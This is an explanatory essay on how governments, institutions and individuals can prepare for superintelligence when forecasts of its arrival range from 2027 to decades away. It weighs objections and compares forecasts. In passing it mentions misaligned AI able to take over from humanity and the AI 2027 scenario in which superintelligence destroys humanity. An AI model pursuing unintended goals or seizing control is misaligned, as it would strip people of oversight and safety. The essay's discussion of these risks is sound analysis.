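# How societies can prepare for superintelligence when its arrival date is uncertain

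## Superintelligence, its uncertain date, and two ways to prepare

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, nobody has built it and nobody knows when anyone will, but some of the people closest to the work expect it, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 spent absorbing the idea that machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" would appear within a lifetime. Some experts now think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), while other estimates put it many decades away.

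This spread of dates makes planning difficult. A government or household that waits for a firm date may run out of time, but one that stakes everything on an early date may waste its effort and lose some credibility if the technology takes another thirty years. Preparation can also take very different forms, such as a student choosing a degree, a ministry drafting an emergency plan, or a group of states negotiating a treaty.

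### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI means little unless its author says what would count. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and the term covers any AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord offers some rough markers for it: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

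In this field, a timeline is someone's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. It is properly a probability distribution, with some chance on next year, some on the year after, and so on. People often give only a single year, but two people who name the same year can have very different distributions.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Computer scientists have discussed the idea since Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1966. The most recent substantial treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It describes an acceleration that would compress years of advances into months or less, a break from the fast but fairly steady progress of recent years. An explosion is only one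 route to superintelligence, but it matters to planners because it would shorten the time between the first clear signs of superintelligence and its arrival.

Most of these terms have blurred edges. Ord argues that words such as AGI are still useful, though some commentators have concluded otherwise. He gives the example of hikers who see a mountain whose peak stands above the clouds. They talk about what it will be like to walk inside a cloud, and then to look down on one. After many hours of climbing they notice a faint haze. Visibility gradually falls to eight metres, and later it starts to improve. The hikers could not agree on a single step at which they entered or left the cloud, but at some point they were inside it and some time later they were above it. These two ideas had also helped them plan in the valley. Without needing to know the exact altitude of the cloud's edge, they had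 decided to rope themselves together for the stretch of poor visibility and to bring cameras for the view from the top.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it. He adds that such concepts are most useful from a distance and least useful near the boundary, which he thinks we are already starting to reach. A *Nature* article in February argued that existing systems should count as AGI; Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the question is open. That is a reason to plan around transformative AI instead, which doesn't require settling what "general intelligence" is. If the world is going to change dramatically at some point, most plans should produce results before then, because the change will probably disrupt any that mature afterwards.

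An AI system can be far above human level at one kind of work and below it at another, whereas a hiker is at only one altitude at a time. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or in attacking and defending computer systems long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. AI's abilities in late 2026 look uneven in much this way.

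### Where AI stands in December 2026

The most widely quoted measure of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's "time horizon" is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs; agents usually finish several times faster than people do. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model scored about 12 hours, though the set had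 so few long tasks that the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November update put recent models at roughly a human working week, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

AI also does much of the work of making AI. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collected. AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would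 take a skilled researcher a few days. The gains are even clearer in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and probably the most famous open question in the subject. Alpöge guided the search, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that specialise in machine-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

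AI models do less well on work that nobody can check automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In OpenAI's own November figures, agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). When the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). AI in December 2026 is therefore superhuman at some tasks and worse than a competent colleague at others, and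 people who weigh those two facts differently predict very different dates for superintelligence.

### What should I do, and what should we do?

One way to prepare is through individual choices. Career is the largest of these, because it takes up most of a person's working effort and is slow to change. Savings and skills come next. A person might save more in case wages fall, or train in work that AI does badly. People may make such choices to protect themselves and their families, or to help the world come through the change in good shape. Discussions often blur these two motives, though the same job can serve one well and the other badly. Ord writes about the second motive, for people deciding how to contribute, and does not discuss personal finance decisions such as how to invest a pension.

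The other way runs through institutions. A government can oblige AI companies to disclose how far they have automated their own research. International bodies can host agreements between rival states and help to verify them. Firms acting under rules can admit outside auditors, and professional associations can decide when a doctor or an engineer may rely on a machine's judgment. For a sense of scale, take the strategy that the research organisation RAND has proposed for the United States, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises. RAND starts from the premise that nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold, and concludes that the country should spend money now to keep its options open. It calls the approach "Freedom of Action". The list of things to pay for includes:

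- research on AI safety, and tools that preserve human agency
- ways of seeing what the most advanced systems can do, at home and abroad, and technology for verifying possible agreements
- an overhaul of the national security institutions
- "break-glass" plans for a crisis, and better public understanding of AI

Hardly any of this is open to a person acting alone, however well informed or well paid.

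One approach is to ask "What should I do?", taking everyone else's behaviour as given and looking for the best move for one person with particular talents and obligations. The other is to ask "What should we do?" and treat everyone's behaviour as the thing to arrange. A good answer to one question can be a poor answer to the other. If many households fear for their jobs and all cut their spending in the same year to save, each is being prudent, but together they may bring on the slump they feared. Similarly, an engineer who believes that AI companies are moving too fast might join one in the hope of influencing it from inside. That may well be the most useful job open to this engineer, but if a thousand capable engineers reason the same way, the companies move faster.

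Something similar happens among people who already work on AI risk. Each may sensibly pick the project that would help most if transformative AI came within three years, but if everyone does this, there may be nobody training students or doing slow foundational research. Ord therefore considers an individual's plan separately from the community's "portfolio" of work, and thinks uncertainty about the date has more implications for the portfolio.

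The two approaches also reinforce each other, since institutions are made up of people who chose to work in them. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. Dafoe's career decision helped expand what governments can do, although this took most of a decade and depended on those governments wanting the help.

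### Three aims of preparation

People who agree that society should prepare for superintelligence may still have different goals. Some want to prevent harm, some want to adapt to change, and some want to influence when or whether the technology arrives.

Preventing harm means making particular bad outcomes less likely or less severe. The best-known example is alignment, the effort to build AI that does what people intend. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also list dangers such as a takeover by whichever humans control the AI, new weapons of mass destruction, and the distortion of public knowledge, along with open questions such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. They reject the view, held by some who expect superintelligence, that alignment is nearly the whole task because humanity would lose control for good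 if it failed and aligned AI would solve every other problem if it succeeded. Some of the other problems would come up before any aligned superintelligence existed to help, and some remedies, such as an agreement to share power after AGI or the repair of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people begin before the intelligence explosion starts.

Adapting means taking the change as given and arranging to live well with it. It includes retraining, emergency plans for mass unemployment, and the careful use of AI inside government so that officials can keep up. Adaptation can overlap with prevention, as in an example from Chan and colleagues. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer each dose of vaccine. When a defence depends on factories and nurses and the threat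 does not, a society needs to have them in place beforehand.

The last aim is to change the date. Measures include limits on how much AI capabilities may rise within a given period, and tools to verify that rivals are keeping to an agreed pace. The date can also move earlier. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if it succeeds, later milestones will probably come sooner. A single measure can serve more than one aim. For example, a rule that a company must have adequate monitoring before it expands its automated research prevents harm and will often cause some delay. The aims can also conflict. A government that adopts AI quickly to adapt may come to depend on the companies it would have to restrain to slow AI development.

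Individuals are less able than institutions to pursue these aims. Someone acting alone can adapt, and can contribute to prevention through a job, but has almost no influence over when superintelligence arrives. Governments and the leading AI companies have some influence over the date, which they don't have with most disasters that societies prepare for, such as earthquakes. AI forecasts therefore depend partly on what people will decide, and careful forecasters state their assumptions about those decisions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows the work down by much.

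## Is an expected arrival a sound basis for planning?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the case for early preparation with a story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity sends an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. In an earlier version, which Russell published in The Independent in 2014 with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, the reply is "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". By 2023 Russell thought the mood had changed, and he told Will Henshall in a *TIME* profile that "humanity returned to the office". More than 30,000 people had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

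The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Superintelligence will come.
2. Its coming will matter enormously.
3. Preparing for it takes a long time, perhaps longer than any clear warning will allow.

If all three hold, people should begin now, even if superintelligence is not expected soon. Russell estimates that it will take around eighty years and still wants work to start, according to passages quoted in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Whether it is too soon to worry depends on both the date and how long a defence takes to build. The first premise is also stronger than it needs to be, since people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes a similar case and assumes only "a real possibility"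 of transformative AI within ten years.

The story also assumes that work done now will be useful. Critics have objected to this assumption, to the stated premises, and to the habit of attaching a year to the warning. The first premise is wrong as stated, because the arrival depends on what people choose to do, but a conditional version is enough for the argument. The claim that AI spreads too slowly for any sudden arrival would weaken the argument more if it covered dangers as well as benefits, but its proponents say it does not. The other objections affect what to prepare and how to talk about it much more than whether to start preparing.

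### The date is unknown

Governments plan around dates. Budgets run by the year, and training schemes have completion dates chosen for a reason. If superintelligence might come in 2027 or in 2070, they seem to have no date to plan around. This is an objection to the inference from the premises to "begin now", not to the premises themselves.

But a planner can decide whether to start without knowing the date. Suppose a measure takes *L* years to complete and a planner is thinking of waiting *w* years first. Begun today, the measure is ready if superintelligence arrives more than *L* years from now. Begun after the wait, it is ready only if the arrival is more than *L* + *w* years away. Waiting therefore loses the benefit in the cases that fall in between:

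expected cost of waiting = P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *w*) × *V*

Here *T* is the number of years until arrival and *V* is the value of having the measure in place. Suppose a regulator needs six years to train a body of inspectors and is considering waiting four years before starting. If it estimates a 25% chance of arrival between six and ten years from now, the expected loss from waiting is a quarter of the inspectors' value. The regulator needs only this rough probability for a window of years to weigh the loss against the salaries it would save and whatever it might learn in the meantime.

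In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes two ways officials misuse uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date they like from the credible range. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that outcome credible too. The other is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord thinks this very probably won't happen until events are already happening, when it will be too late for anything except knee-jerk responses.

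People have correctly warned of an invention without knowing when it would arrive. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this example and adds that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away. Even a distant date would not rule out a threat. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed experts, most of whom placed superintelligence more than 25 years away, and he took this to mean that they saw no threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that the same answers could have been reported under the headline "75 percent of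 experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

Military planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they draw up responses before they settle the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends treating AI forecasts the same way, as scenarios to prepare for. It also recommends that planners name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The study came out in April, and the latest figures from METR and Anthropic already give planners reason to watch closely for both.

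If the arrival date is unknown, societies cannot plan backwards from a deadline. They also have reason to prefer programmes that give some protection after two years over those that deliver nothing until the tenth.

### People are building it

The aliens in Russell's analogy will come whatever humanity does, but AI depends on engineers to design it, investors to pay for it and governments to permit it. Henshall points out that Russell himself spent the first half of his career helping to bring advanced AI closer, and co-wrote the textbook from which many of his successors learned the subject. The first premise is therefore false as written, because superintelligence will come only if people keep trying to build it. Critics add that talk of arrival encourages fatalism, because if superintelligence is coming anyway, restraint looks pointless and every company might as well try to be first.

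Some people who worry about AI safety imagine a future in which AI systems own and run companies, and they hope alignment will make it safe. In a July 2026 keynote, published in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that such a future would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He thinks treating it as inevitable means giving up without trying to prevent it.

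How far this objection applies depends on who is planning. The labour ministry of a small country cannot stop the leading AI companies, so it can treat superintelligence as an outside event, like the arrival of the aliens. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes that slowing the technology would likely be a good thing if there were an elegant way to do it. Without a coordinated global slowdown, he says, the world is left with "powerful technology being developed at breakneck pace". He treats the race as a given, although his own company is one of its leaders. Any single company can truthfully say that the race would continue without it, but the companies and the governments that oversee them could change its course together.

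Planners can avoid the problem by assuming only that superintelligence will probably come if its builders continue. Nobody has yet arranged for them to stop, so this conditional premise is enough to justify preparing. It also adds the option of slowing the builders down, which Russell's story leaves out.

Forecasters have begun to state what their forecasts assume. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, admitted that it had not made clear whether it was predicting what would happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. It now forecasts the latter. The group also changed its model so that it can estimate how limits on computing power would affect the pace. Sarma and colleagues ask for this kind of forecast. They think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening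 does little to help them judge whether anything they do would change it.

It is hard to say how much fatalism comes from describing superintelligence as something that will arrive. Forecasts can affect what they predict, and a confident early date may well attract money and competitors. But people can take the prospect seriously without becoming fatalistic, as those who signed the 2023 letter did when they asked for a pause.

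### Abilities grow unevenly and spread slowly

Other critics doubt that there will be a single event to prepare for. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to staff at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI will become very powerful but sees "a continuum rather than a discrete point". The lack of a sharp boundary does little by itself to weaken the argument, since Ord's hikers could plan for a cloud without knowing where it began. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more serious version of the objection, about how technologies change societies, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). If they are right, the first premise is confused, because there is no single thing to come, and the third is much less urgent, because slow change leaves time to adapt.

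"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, but it denies that AI will transform society suddenly. It separates the invention of new methods, the design of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limit, and most of the effects on society come at the last one. The paper's main historical case is electric power. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, productivity gains were hard to find. Factory owners had to learn to lay out the whole building around the production line, and to hire and train people differently, before the new motors raised productivity.

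Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, and most used statistical techniques that are decades old. There are good reasons for this caution. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast engineers could expand testing on real roads.

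The two also reject the usual concept of superintelligence. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the power to change one's surroundings is what matters, and that humans have always got this power from tools. AI alone should therefore be compared with people working with AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

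None of this leads them to recommend doing nothing. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep functioning, and they sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to act, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government
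- defences that help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that suit normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting competition and releasing open models that anyone can run

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people on both sides will support them. They recommend the last group only with caution and a readiness to change course. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many actors have powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models. The knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. If nonproliferation succeeded, a flaw in one dominant model would expose everyone who relied on it. Similarly, computer worms spread so well in the 2000s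 partly because so many machines ran Windows.

The essay partly persuaded the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed about the economy, where growth was ordinary, unemployment was under 5% and even jobs that looked vulnerable were still growing. He disagreed about danger, because AI keeps developing abilities that its makers did not foresee, and he thought this justified extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explained that their case for slow economic change rests on the speed of diffusion, but their view of misuse does not, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. Misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders,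 and on how resilient the targets are.

This concession matters for the arrival argument because economic benefits may spread over decades while a new kind of attack appears within weeks of a model's release. Slow diffusion then makes early preparation more urgent, since organisations such as hospitals and schools that take years to adopt useful tools will probably also take years to adopt defences against harmful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the same essay that the best open models trail the leading ones by only a few months, so restricting access gains a few months at most. They also concede that efforts to build resilience have gone badly so far in the United States. Resilience requires many agencies and institutions to act together, and the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and transparency.

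In his July keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that people conflate self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, none of which guarantees the others. An AI that had designed its own successor would still need clinical trials to prove that a cancer drug works, and those can take 10 to 15 years. He also reported that the capabilities of leading agents had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

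The evidence since then is mixed. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, but by November Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is some evidence against his claim, though he also expected AI to excel at checkable work, which includes mathematics. On messier research, Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* cites two case studies from August in which agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

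Narayanan and Kapoor's account is a strong argument against any plan that waits for a single day on which everything changes. It is a much weaker argument against starting to prepare now, which they largely support. Planners would do better to expect several arrivals. AI that can break into hospital networks, AI that can do most office work and AI that can run a research programme may come years apart, and each requires different preparations with different lead times.

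### Too little is known to prepare well

In his review for Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the asteroid is the wrong comparison because astronomers would know its path, whereas Russell warns only that some sort of thing will interact with us in some way. He finds a closer parallel in a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when hardly anyone could have done anything useful about them. In such cases, he argues, it is usually best to collect general resources and wait to learn more. Engineers have nearly always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing. Russell's proposal also demanded a lot, since the whole field would have to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build machines that infer what people want.

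This objection challenges the assumption that early work will turn out to be useful. In a milder version, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have made sense to think about an industrial world, but not to try to predict electricity. A review in the law journal Jotwell takes them to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets.

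This argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2020. Hanson wanted concrete systems to examine, and there are now many of them, including agents that do part of the research at the companies that built them. He also expected people to know a lot more a decade before the event. They might, but a decade's notice is not guaranteed. Russell recalls in *Scientific American* that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Much of the disagreement is about whether the present is more like 1500 or 1939. It is closer to 1939, because companies are openly trying to build the technology and there are already systems to study.

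Even on Hanson's terms, collecting general resources is a demanding form of preparation. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 proposal for AI governance, acknowledges that experts disagree about when transformative AI will come, what form it will take and which risks it will bring, but concludes that delay has risks of its own. In a related argument, LawAI says that a technology with such large consequences for national security will need some government oversight whatever form it takes, so governments should build the capacity for oversight now. Officials who understand AI and have the legal power to find out what companies are doing would be useful in almost any future.

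The objection is much stronger against detailed rules. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a law which labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" may be poorly targeted, because risk varies more between tasks within a field than between fields. The industry's structure also keeps changing. A few years ago there was no sharp division between companies that build general models and those that adapt them for customers, and a law that ignores this division may give duties to a firm that cannot carry them out. These problems are a reason to spend early money on people, information and flexible powers, and to attach a revision date to any detailed rule.

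### A named year may pass quietly

The last objection is that even if the argument is correct, acting on it in public could backfire. A warning that names a year attracts attention, but if the year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the warning along with the date.

The test case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Eli Lifland, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, unchecked development produces a superintelligence that destroys humanity. Lifland said in an interview that nobody had produced a good scenario that followed events all the way through (Filan, 2026, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). The detail won the scenario a large audience, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance. The year in the title was slightly out of date by publication, because Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought an intelligence explosion as likely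 as not, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and because it was still his single most likely year.

The difference between a forecast's likeliest year and its median can be large, though readers rarely notice it. A more recent forecast by Kokotajlo is for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The likeliest year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then, because so much of the probability lies in a long tail of later years. His median is 2030.

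In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's headline was "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists what such reports got wrong. Articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere implied that the team had been confident of 2027, which it never was. They also exaggerated the shift by comparing the year once considered most likely with a newer figure of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months.

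Marcus, a critic of the AI 2027 scenario, reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, felt he had been sold "a bill of goods". Ord, writing for Forethought, expects more reactions like this in 2027. So many people heard of the scenario, and so many outlets presented an illustration as a sharp prediction, that he expects some people to dismiss its authors and perhaps everyone associated with them. Ord says most people read a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", not as a median, as academics may hope. He fears that if transformative AI takes until 2035, those who warned of it may have lost much of their influence by the time it matters most.

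Critics may have dismissed *AI 2027* too soon. FutureSearch's one-year review, *AI 2027 Update*, found that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. By the summer, the AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Whatever happens in 2027, a group that needs officials to listen for the next twenty years should not stake its reputation on a forecast that names one year.

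The obvious remedy is to give a range, as Russell's aliens did. Ord imagines a smart policymaker reading Kokotajlo's forecast and concluding that the arrival could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range, which Ord considers a pretty good summary. But a range makes a poor headline, and officials may find it easier to ignore than a date. Giving a range also doesn't stop a successful warning from being mistaken for a failed prediction. If the warning persuades governments to slow AI down, the dangerous years will pass quietly, and critics will say the forecast was wrong. Forecasters can guard against this only by saying every time that their dates assume nobody slows the work, and they depend on newspapers to report that assumption.

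## What forecasts can tell a planner about the date

A forecaster who names one year may mean the mode, which is the most likely single year, or the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two would be the same in a symmetrical distribution, but nearly all forecasts of advanced AI are lopsided. The probability rises steeply over the next few years and then tails off over decades, because advanced AI cannot arrive before today but can always take longer than expected. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

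Kokotajlo's forecast is lopsided. Its most likely year is 2028 and its median is 2030, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. In his essay for Forethought, Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, which ends in January 2029, a 35% chance during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still.

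A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. The AI would have a 28% chance of arriving before the plan was ready and a 37% chance of arriving after that term, in which case the planner would have passed over slow projects that had time to mature. These probabilities, which a planner could not work out from the single year 2030, also show the benefit of speed. A measure ready by January 2029 would have a 72% chance of being in time, while one that took four years longer would have only a 37% chance.

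### What each forecast is a forecast of

Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will match top experts, whereas Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Both groups were told to assume that such AI would arrive this century. Without that assumption, the medians could be later but not earlier.

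Several other forecasts fall between these. Sarma and colleagues report the community estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. METR's *Notes* include Thomas Kwa's simple, eight-parameter model of when AI will automate its own development.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
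| Kwa, February 2026 | Automation of 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | about 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | 2038 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |

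Wording can shift these dates by decades. When the 2023 survey asked about the "full automation of labor" instead, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later. But Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree about how fast AI will improve, and their definitions don't explain the gap between their dates. The panel's AI only has to beat good professionals, whereas Kokotajlo's has to match the very best, yet the panel's dates are almost twenty years later.

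Some of these forecasts are becoming dated. Kokotajlo's numbers are from early 2026, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since forecast that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. That is a narrower ability, so the new forecast does not replace his 2030 median, but it suggests that the group's expected dates have moved earlier. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics.

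### Does disagreement call for a wide range?

Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people with different views are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, though that happens about half the time. His second reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who is known for long timelines, each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord suggests in the Forethought essay that averaging the three would be reasonable.

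Averaging has a definite effect on the spread:

variance of the combined forecast = average of the experts' variances + variance of their mean dates

Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2030 and another's on 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years. A planner who trusts them equally gets a combined forecast with a standard deviation of about eleven years, more than twice that of either expert. If the planner gives 90% of the weight to the first expert, the standard deviation falls to about eight years. Disagreement between experts therefore makes the date much less certain, unless the planner has strong grounds for trusting one of them.

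Few planners have grounds for preferring one group's forecasts to another's. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters know how to forecast, but Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise matters more. In one tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate. Staff at AI companies have the advantage of seeing models that nobody else has seen, but they also have a stake in the answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, but outsiders could not check the basis for his forecast.

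Ord's case has two weaknesses. First, a planner who averages forecasts of different events will get a range that is too wide, because some of the disagreement is about definitions. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Second, much of Ord's evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, when experts knew far less about what AI would be able to do. The spring 2026 panel partly answers this objection, since its members had seen three more years of progress and still gave dates well after Kokotajlo's.

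Even a broad range of forecast dates can shift. Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who points out that "short timelines" used to mean expecting human-level AI in ten to twenty years, and that many people with "long" timelines now expect it within that time.

### What faster progress in 2026 changes

If experts disagree because they lack evidence, the past year might have supplied some. The most striking comes from OpenAI, which in November published figures on its models' pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well the model does this by its loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress on this measure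 is key to understanding how AI advances.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examine the losses of 13 models released since 2022. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

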